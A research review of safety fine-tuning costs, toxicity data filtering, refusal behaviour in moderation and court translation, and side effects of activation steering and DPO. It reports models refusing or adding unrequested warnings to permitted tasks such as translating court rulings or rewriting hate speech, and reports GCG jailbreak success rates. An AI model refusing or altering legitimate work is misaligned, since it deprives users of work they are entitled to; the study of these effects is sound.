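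Xie and colleagues argue that departing from the model's own way of writing causes the loss. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's solutions to MATH-500 problems became less similar to its solutions before training, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. This correlation is weak evidence for their explanation, because if the model answers a mathematics problem with a refusal or a fragment, that answer will be both wrong and unlike its earlier solutions.

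The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changes the data and leaves the training settings alone. With 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The 29.0% and the earlier 16.4% should describe the same condition, so single runs are evidently noisy. But the rewriting also replaces a stock sentence, repeated a thousand times, with longer and more varied reasoning. Rewriting helped least on STAR-1, which already contained real reasoning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing the stock sentence, whoever writes the replacement.

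Much of the original data may also be unnecessary. Ten examples from DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 55.1% to 5.7%, and ten from STAR-1 cut them to 3.1%, lower than with the full dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model can already recognize harmful requests and needs only a prompt to act on this. However, the refusals were crude, and the model also refused many harmless requests.

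The paper's most striking result comes from QLoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With QLoRA and rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B gave harmful answers 4.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on the reasoning tests, slightly above its score before safety fine-tuning. In the comparison run with the original refusals, the scores on three other safety tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro were identical, down to the decimal, to those of the model before fine-tuning. Either that run barely changed the model or something went wrong in it. The result with rewritten refusals doesn't depend on that run, but it doesn't show how much is due to the rewriting and how much to QLoRA, which also used a lower learning rate.

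### Reinforcement learning with protected gradients

Sun and colleagues fine-tune on fixed answers for only 100 safety examples, as a warm-up, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. The training text therefore stays close to what the model would write anyway. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

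The same training run includes mathematics, code and general questions. At each step, the method calculates $g_s$, the change to the weights that safety training calls for, and $g_r$, the change that the reasoning problems call for. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

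For example, a model with two weights might have $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-3, 4)$. The safety update would push the first weight in the opposite direction to the one that helps reasoning. The inner product is $-3$, so the correction gives $\tilde g_s = (0, 4)$, which leaves the first weight unchanged and keeps the rest of the update.

Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the corrected safety update never reduces performance on the reasoning objective. Each step can still reduce it by an amount on the order of the squared learning rate, and these losses can add up over a long run. In practice, the correction also protects only the skills needed for the sampled reasoning problems, much as with InstructGPT.

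They tested three distilled DeepSeek models. General ability is the average of AIME24, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU.

| Model size | Safety score before / after (%) | General ability before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 / 82.7 | 45.9 / 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 / 92.8 | 65.5 / 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 / 94.3 | 73.4 / 73.8 |

These are the best results so far for a large gain in safety with little loss in performance, though some drops are hidden in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7% to 64.6% on MMLU. The first drop is about ten problems and could be chance. The second is less likely to be chance if the researchers ran the full MMLU, which is a much larger test.

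They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its share of safe answers on a test of reasoning safety rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The comparison at that size includes no mathematics or code, so it can't show that the largest model kept its reasoning ability.

The protective steps seem to matter less than the choice of reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 when the researchers left out either the gradient correction or the reasoning problems, compared with 93.1% with the full method and 92.8% before safety training. That loss of about two points is far smaller than the 43 points s1.1-32B lost after training on short refusals. However, supervised training also did less harm to these models. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost about 4 points of general ability after training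 on STAR-1 in Sun and colleagues' tests, while s1.1-7B lost 17 points with the same dataset in Xie and colleagues' tests. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that the starting model matters as well as the method.

### Is the loss inherent?

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and adds that the known remedies still leave a slight loss. The survey covers papers up to June 2025, before the two methods above appeared.

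The large losses are avoidable. When Xie and colleagues trained all of s1.1-7B's weights on refusals in their original wording, its accuracy was 18.5%, compared with 59.2% when they trained a few additional weights on a rewritten version of the same refusals. Harmful answers were rare in both cases (1.2% and 4.7%). A collapse like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment results from the training setup, which used a stock thought, no harmless examples, and a high learning rate applied to every weight. Huang and colleagues note that their results may not extend to reinforcement learning.

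Researchers don't yet know whether a good training method can eliminate the loss. Sun and colleagues' three distilled models changed by at most 1.5 points in either direction, on an average that gives a fifth of its weight to the 30 problems of AIME24. Xie and colleagues' QLoRA run gained 1.4 points, on an average that gives a quarter of its weight to the 198 questions of GPQA. Neither result is precise enough to distinguish no loss from a small one. The evidence also comes almost entirely from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. A developer may accept a loss of one or two points in exchange for a model that no longer answers most harmful requests. But better training may not be able to remove all of the loss, because certain harmful and useful answers draw on the same knowledge. For example, a model that can't say what a Spanish swearword means is safer by Huang and colleagues'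 measure but worse at Spanish.

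## Tasks that require understanding toxic language

A model that should never write abuse may still have to process it. Moderators use language models to decide whether a comment is a threat, courts use them to translate and summarise rulings on violent crimes, and campaigners use them to draft replies to hate speech. In each case, the model has to understand toxic or disturbing text that someone else wrote.

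Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, distinguish whether a request contains toxic text from whether the task itself is acceptable. For example, a model should agree to rewrite a hateful post in polite language, because the task is acceptable even though the request contains toxic text. Toxicity tests like RealToxicityPrompts don't measure whether a model does such tasks, because they score only what the model writes.

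General benchmarks don't measure whether a model can recognise abuse either. MMLU and GSM8K contain almost no abusive language, so a model could lose this ability and still score as well as before. Of the seven detoxification papers in the earlier comparison of benchmarks, only *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* tested recognition, using implicit hate.

### Removing toxic text from the training data

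The most detailed evidence on recognition comes from experiments that change the training data. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of two large corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (very light filtering) to 0.3 (strict). They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

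To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and scored it on four test sets of offensive or hateful text. To test generation, they had the models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a second set about gender, race and religion. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions from about 30 datasets. The table gives the results for C4, with all changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered data. DynaHate is a test set of sentences that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers.

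| Filter | Data kept (%) | Recognition, DynaHate round 4 | Recognition, average change (%) | Toxic generation, average change (%) | Question answering, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
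| 0.3 | 61 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity. The average understates the loss on difficult examples. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen fell from 91.1 to 90.2, but on the hardest DynaHate round it fell from 84.2 to 75.6, which means the model made about 50% more mistakes. These losses remained after fine-tuning on each task's training data. In Welbl and colleagues' study, PPLM's toxicity classifier, which uses the language model's activations, also had a slightly lower F1 score after the strictest filtering.

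Moderate filtering, at a threshold of 0.7, reduced toxic generation by about a quarter and recognition of toxic language by less than 2%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. However, the measured reduction in toxic generation is partly circular, because the document filter and the evaluation of generated text both used Perspective scores. The recognition tests avoid this problem because they use other labels.

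Question answering also got worse, most of all on datasets built from web pages (−4.4 with the strictest filter) and Wikipedia (−3.8). Longpre and colleagues note that having less training data could be the cause. It is probably not the only cause, since the inverse filter removed more data than the filter at 0.9 and the resulting model did better on both recognition and question answering. Toxicity filters may also hurt performance by removing higher-quality text. In both corpora, highly toxic documents were longer than average and scored higher for text quality than the least toxic ones. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but they are also well edited.

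The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. The study trained only 28 models of this size across all its experiments, which also varied the age, quality and sources of the data, so each setting apparently had a single training run. The overall pattern is more reliable because it also appeared on the Pile, where the strictest filter lowered toxic generation by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%.

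### Adding toxic text to the training data

Longpre and colleagues measured generation in models that had not been detoxified after pretraining. Most developers train their models further, which could change which pretraining data are best. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding toxic text to the pretraining data and then detoxifying the models.

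They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed constant while the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

They then tried to reduce toxicity with a prompt asking for respectful output and with activation steering, which shifted the output of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general instruction and preference data. Perspective scored the continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the result for the model trained on clean data, then for the model trained with 10% toxic data. The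 last column gives the language modelling loss on ordinary web text.

| Intervention | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
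| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model without intervention, but less toxic after any of the interventions. With steering, toxicity was lowest when around 10% of the training data was toxic. At larger shares, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the clean model.

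The toxic data did little measurable harm to the base models' other abilities. With equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with clean data, 32.1% with 10% toxic data and 32.8% with 20%. The average on eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%. However, MMLU scores this close to chance are weak evidence about knowledge. Li and colleagues ran these benchmarks only before the interventions. After steering, they measured only toxicity, language modelling loss and resistance to attacks, so the effect of steering on task accuracy is unknown.

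#### Why toxic data might make steering easier

Li and colleagues propose that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

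where each $v$ is a direction of length 1 in the model's activations. Suppose steering shifts the activations by 10 units against the toxicity direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for, say, informal speech, the shift also moves the activations by 8 units along the second direction. With an overlap of 0.2 it moves them by only 2, which should do less damage.

The first test of the idea used a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, each a repeating sequence of symbols. Features whose sequences had few examples were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples reduced their entanglement to roughly 0.8, about the same as the others.

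The Olmo-1B experiments used probes, simple linear classifiers that separate toxic from harmless text using the output of a single attention head. Probes on the model with 25% toxic data were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the clean model (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads with especially high probe accuracy, which matters more for steering. Of the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic for the model trained on 4chan, compared with 6 for the clean model.

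The probes show that toxicity became easier to read from the activations, but not that it overlapped less with other features, which Li and colleagues measured only in the toy model. The losses in the table even seem to suggest that the overlap increased. Less overlap should make steering less damaging, but strong steering raised perplexity by 84% in the model with toxic data and by 32% in the clean one.

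Comparing the models at equal steering strength may not be fair, since the same setting also removed much more toxicity from the model trained on 4chan. At similar levels of toxicity, the results are mixed. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model (16.3 against 19.8) and did far less damage (a loss of 2.65 against 2.88). On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears at the stronger settings, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88. The ToxiGen results may look better partly because the probes were trained on ToxiGen, if the steering used the same probes, as the paper implies.

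The DPO results are better evidence that the effect is real. DPO brought the RealToxicityPrompts score to 13.0 with toxic training data and 29.7 without it, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning showed only a small difference, so toxic training data helped some methods much more than others.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the model with toxic data and 46% on the clean one. With 200 prompts, this 7.5-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Strong steering may also have made the model's output too incoherent to be harmful.

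The paper's claim to definitively answer whether developers should filter toxic data is too strong. The models were very small and were trained on little text by current standards. All the toxic text came from one forum, 4chan, where posts are also informal and conversational, unlike most of C4. Without a control that adds harmless forum posts, it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity.

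### What the two studies imply for testing

The studies agree that training on toxic data makes a base model write more toxic text and also recognise it better. Li and colleagues, who used a prompt with four solved examples instead of fine-tuning, also found that detection on ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose. Evaluations should therefore score recognition and generation separately. The strictest filter in the 2023 study halved toxic generation but led to more mistakes on DynaHate, and a single toxicity score would show only the improvement.

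The studies lead to different advice about filtering because they measured generation at different stages. Among Li and colleagues' base models, the clean one was less toxic on both test sets, but the ranking reversed on both after DPO. A developer who plans to use DPO could therefore choose the wrong data by comparing only base models. That comparison still matters for a developer who releases the base model, since users may never apply the later steps.

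The two corpora also differ, which makes the advice less contradictory than it looks. Longpre and colleagues left out the bad-word filter that C4's makers had used, and about 14% of the data in their unfiltered version came from documents that scored above 0.7. The clean corpus in the 2025 study had already lost most such text. That study's results may therefore support filtering less, but they don't show that adding 4chan would help a developer with unfiltered web data.

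Another option is to keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that attach a toxicity score or label to each training text and then ask the model for non-toxic output. Both lowered the ToxiGen score to about 20 but barely changed the RealToxicityPrompts score. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) suggests that the timing of such labels matters. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on a model given harmfulness labels during pretraining, and about 30% of the time on one given them only in later training. Ideally, an evaluation of a data choice should also test the model after the ordinary fine-tuning that users may do.

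There are still reasons to filter some training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds its results on texts about AI behaviour consistent with models benefiting from bad examples, but it sees a role for removing especially harmful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering remains the safer choice for knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses, because the safeguards added after pretraining are weak. A model's understanding of dangerous technical knowledge is itself a risk, whereas its understanding of insults is useful to moderators and adds little danger.

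### Chat models that won't do the task

A chat model may recognise toxic text but refuse to work with it, which can make it useless for moderation even if it scores well on recognition. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), GPT-5 refused a significant number of examples in a test of detecting hateful images with text, while most other models refused almost none. The paper's standard evaluation leaves refused examples out of the scores. If a model refused a fifth of the examples and classified 90% of the rest correctly, its reported accuracy would be 90%, even though it classified only 72% of the full set correctly. An evaluation for moderation should count refusals as failures, or at least report them beside the accuracy.

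Refusals can also reduce accuracy indirectly. Moderators who lack a good classifier for a language often translate posts into English and use an English classifier. Meta's *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in 13 of 16 languages, this works better than using classifiers trained on other kinds of data. But Llama 3.1 8B, a safety-tuned chat model, refused to translate some toxic posts. An English classifier that is given a refusal instead of the post will probably rate it as harmless.

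Fine-tuning the model on translation lowered the refusal rate in all 17 languages tested. Toxicity detection improved in only 11 of them, mostly languages with plenty of training data, so fewer refusals didn't always mean better detection. The refusal rates are uncertain for some languages, since annotators confirmed only 40% of the sampled refusals in Arabic, compared with all of those in Thai and German.

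Im and colleagues measured how often nine models, including GPT-4o mini and several open models, refused to rewrite hate speech politely. The posts came from three English datasets. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and dataset. These rates include answers that did the task but added moral advice.

The models refused posts about some topics more often than others. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the original data. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex. A moderation tool built on these models would therefore fail more often on attacks against some groups than others.

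A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model understands the text. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese posts, which Im and colleagues think probably reflects a failure to notice abuse in Chinese. They used this to reduce refusals on one English dataset from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating posts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them and translating the results back. But they report toxicity scores only for the original posts, so it's unclear whether the rewrites were less toxic.

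#### Translations with added warnings

Counting refusals misses answers that do the task but change the result. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested how models translate and summarise rulings from a Swiss court, whose staff use small models on the court's own computers for this work, in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. The researchers chose 100 passages for the severity of their content, 89 of them about sexual offences or minors, and produced 5,200 prompts in German, French, Italian and English. They ran each prompt three times, and a panel of three LLM judges looked for refusals and for added warnings about the content.

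| Model | Refused, summary / translation (%) | Added a warning, summary / translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 / 6.4 | 3.7 / 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 / 7.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 / 0.2 | 10.5 / 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 / 0.2 | 8.2 / 26.5 |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A warning might be harmless in a chat, but in a legal translation it adds text that is not in the court's original. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of translations of the same passages into German, a difference that an English-only test would not have shown.

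Court rulings describe crimes in neutral language, so most of these passages are not toxic in the narrow sense, but they test the related problem of how models handle disturbing material. Qwen's result shows that a current chat model can translate them without refusals or warnings, though not that the translations were accurate. The researchers tried to measure whether models had softened the content, but the judges' scores disagreed too much to be usable. A model that turned a graphic description into a vague one would therefore still get a perfect result. Checking for this would require bilingual readers to compare the translations with the originals.

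#### Weaker replies to hate speech

Safety measures can also weaken an answer without making it look like a refusal. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had a small Mistral model write replies to posts from a white supremacist forum. They ran the model with and without a four-sentence safety prompt that told it, among other things, to avoid harmful content and promote fairness.

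Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies on a scale from 1 to 5. The strength of the arguments averaged 3.04 with the safety prompt and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference. Ratings for politeness and suitable style were almost the same, as were the safety scores from OpenAI's moderation service. With the safety prompt, the model more often denounced the post in general terms and called for a fairer society, and less often answered the post's argument.

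The experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters, and a prompt is a much milder intervention than safety fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models. Still, the difference between the two sets of replies appeared only when people judged how well the replies performed the task. Toxicity scores and refusal counts would have shown no meaningful difference.

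## Side effects on other behaviours, and what remains inside the model

Bonaldi and colleagues noticed the weaker replies to hate speech only because they asked volunteers to rate the arguments. Evaluators easily miss side effects they didn't think to test for. Some recent studies look for such effects by changing one behaviour and then measuring many others. They mostly use activation steering, which takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times.

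### Measuring many behaviours after one change

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three small chat models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less (make fewer false or unsupported statements), show less social bias or refuse fewer harmful requests. They reduced refusals to test how robust the models' safety training was. They then used 18 datasets to measure the target behaviour and others, including flattery, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views.

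All five methods compare activations on contrasting examples to find a direction for the target behaviour. DIM, ACE and CAA use the difference between the two average activations, while PCA and LAT use the direction in which the activations or their differences vary most. DIM and ACE then remove the activations' component along that direction, and ACE replaces it with a typical value. The other three methods add a multiple of the direction to the activations.

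If $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1, the two main measures are

$$\mathrm{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}, \qquad \mathrm{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of datasets for the target behaviour and $O$ the set for all other behaviours. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 25%. Entanglement is the typical size of the unintended changes. (Li and colleagues used the same word for a different quantity, the overlap between directions inside a model.) If three other scores change by +0.06, −0.06 and 0, entanglement is 0.049, although the average change is zero. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts an improvement in another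 behaviour against the method.

Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. Each cell gives the ratio for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order, and a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse.

| Method | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | −0.66 / 0.30 / 0.49 | 5.22 / 5.61 / 6.88 |
| ACE | −0.96 / 0.33 / 1.20 | 2.00 / 4.19 / 2.15 |
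| CAA | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.24 | −0.41 / 4.26 / −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 / 1.76 / 0.58 | 1.77 / 2.13 / 5.31 |
| LAT | −0.31 / 0.20 / 0.92 | 7.05 / 1.42 / 8.37 |

No method is best in every case, and the ratio can be high for a method that has very little effect. LAT has the highest ratios for bias, but no method reached 20% effectiveness on that target. A method with 8% effectiveness and an entanglement of 0.01 has a ratio of 8, while one with 60% effectiveness and an entanglement of 0.10 has a ratio of 6. Many developers would prefer the second method, so they need to see effectiveness and entanglement separately.

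Methods with the same aim also had different side effects. On Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported factual claims, but PCA made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while CAA made it do so more often. Finding no harmful side effects from one method therefore doesn't mean that another method with the same target has none.

Social behaviours, such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation, changed a lot, as did moral and political judgements. Average entanglement for these groups exceeded 10 percentage points on Llama and reached about 5 on the other models. The largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model.

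The smaller social effects are uncertain. Each social dataset has only about 110 prompts, and chance-corrected agreement between the LLM judge and human raters averages 0.71. If the answers before and after steering varied independently, chance alone would typically change a score by 4 to 7 points. The entanglement measure squares these changes, so random changes in either direction increase it. Siu and colleagues advise readers to treat the social results as trends, which seems right for all but the largest drops.

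They also tested two ways to limit side effects. The first, part of the standard set-up, is a filter that rejects steering settings if they change the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, intervenes only when a prompt resembles the target material. This worked well for refusal but intervened too often for bias, because the bias prompts looked like ordinary instructions. The same problem could arise with toxicity, since many web sentences that lead to toxic continuations look harmless.

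### A matrix of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects 66 others. The behaviours include coding habits, empathy and the detection of harmful intent. In each of three open models, they could reliably steer between 47 and 52 behaviours. For each of these, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four samples at each strength. An LLM judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

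Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in a random direction changed scores by about 0.007. Some effects were much larger, such as a 1.09-point rise in Gemma-3-4B's score for initiative when it was steered towards clearer explanations of policy.

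Almost all of these effects appeared in text that would pass common quality checks. Ong and colleagues limited the steering strength so that perplexity rose by at most 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. They later found that three behaviours in one model had exceeded these limits. A detoxification paper that reports only perplexity and repetition could therefore miss dozens of changes in how a model answers.

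Counting the side effects somewhat overstates their variety. A single pattern, a shift between fuller and terser answers, explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. A model that elaborates more tends to score higher for examples, explanation and initiative together. Still, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern.

Side effects often depended on which of two behaviours was steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A common shortcut predicts side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering directions, but this value is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't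 predict opposite effects. The best version of the shortcut explained at most 23% of the variation.

A forecasting method based on the model's ordinary activations did better. For the largest predicted effects, it was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. These forecasts could help developers choose what to test, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

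The judge is the weak point of the study. A second LLM agreed closely with its scores (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four, including empathy and harmful-intent detection. For the other eleven, it is unclear whether the matrix measures the labelled behaviours.

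### Safety and capability costs

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied how steering affects resistance to harmful requests. In their main experiments, they steered three chat models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking or self-awareness. The average success rate of attacks on the models' safety training rose from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Even steering towards shorter answers raised it by 8 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B.

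Much of this cost was avoidable. Li and Kasneci learned a direction $r$ of length 1 and removed it from the steering vector $v$:

$$v^* = v - r\,(r^\top v)$$

They then rescaled $v^*$ to the original length. They trained $r$ to restore refusals of harmful requests while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. Average attack success fell to 15.7%, 7.5% and 2.3% on the three models, and most of the intended effect remained.

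They also ran MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. These are the results for the original self-awareness vector. Each cell gives the unsteered score, then the changes in points from steering towards and away from self-awareness.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0 / −1.8 / −4.5 | 73.0 / +0.1 / −1.5 | 77.9 / −0.8 / +0.1 |
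| GSM8K | 81.9 / −5.9 / −3.3 | 86.4 / −0.3 / −3.7 | 90.3 / −1.7 / −3.0 |
| IFEval | 84.7 / −1.2 / −0.4 | 81.2 / −0.7 / +0.6 | 86.6 / −1.6 / −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 67.5 / 0.0 / −2.6 | 57.2 / 0.0 / −5.7 | 62.5 / +1.1 / −9.5 |

Steering Qwen2.5-14B away from self-awareness left its MMLU score almost unchanged but reduced its number of correct answers on TriviaQA by 15%. This resembles the collapse in the SafeEdit experiments, though it is much milder. On Llama, MMLU fell more than TriviaQA, so neither test can replace the other. The corrected vector still lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TriviaQA score by 7.9 points. Li and Kasneci claim that their correction has little effect on general ability, but they are comparing it with the original steering vector, not with the unsteered model.

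Li and Kasneci's three original vectors each lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 5.6 to 6.8 points when they steered towards the target behaviour, whereas reasoning scores in *SteeringSafety* changed by less than two points. The test format may explain part of this gap, because *SteeringSafety* used multiple-choice tests and GSM8K requires a written solution. The studies also used different steering vectors and strengths, which may also contribute.

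### How far these results apply to toxicity

Steering to reduce toxicity shifts activations in the same way as steering for refusal, bias or hallucination, so it could plausibly cause similar side effects. But their size can't be predicted from those cases, because it depended on the method, the model and the target.

The bias experiments come closest to measuring toxicity because some of them use ToxiGen. In that test, however, the model only has to agree or disagree with hateful statements. A model could reject every statement and still write insults when it continues a sentence from the web.

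Results on refusal are a poor substitute too. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusal, Llama did much worse on the ToxiGen statements, but Qwen hardly changed. So a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and its response to hateful statements can change independently. The steering studies are even weaker evidence about methods that filter the training data or fine-tune the model. Researchers studying toxicity steering would need to run their own tests, preferably including social behaviours and questions that require written answers.

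### What DPO changes inside a model

Even broad behavioural tests can't show whether a detoxified model has lost the ability to write toxic text or has only stopped using it. Two studies of DPO examined the model's weights and activations to find out.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP. Its output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron $i$, and $m_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation for the current text $x$. The vector makes some next words more likely and others less likely, and the activation sets the strength of the effect.

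In their 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They looked for neurons whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the classifier's, and many of these vectors promoted swearwords or insults. After DPO, every set of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. The toxic vectors were essentially unchanged, but their neurons were less active on prompts that had previously led to toxic text. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had made many tiny changes across the layers, which together kept the activations away from the regions that trigger these neurons.

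The high cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself that the detoxified model kept the ability to produce toxic text, since the same small changes were enough to halve the toxicity score. The researchers showed this more convincingly by making a limited change to the detoxified model, which returned toxicity to about its original level and barely changed perplexity.

### Why a few toxic neurons are not enough

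*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* tested this explanation on four models, including GPT-2 Medium. In each original model, the researchers set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If lower activation of toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, changing only those neurons should have reproduced most of the drop. The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify on the challenge prompts.

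| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

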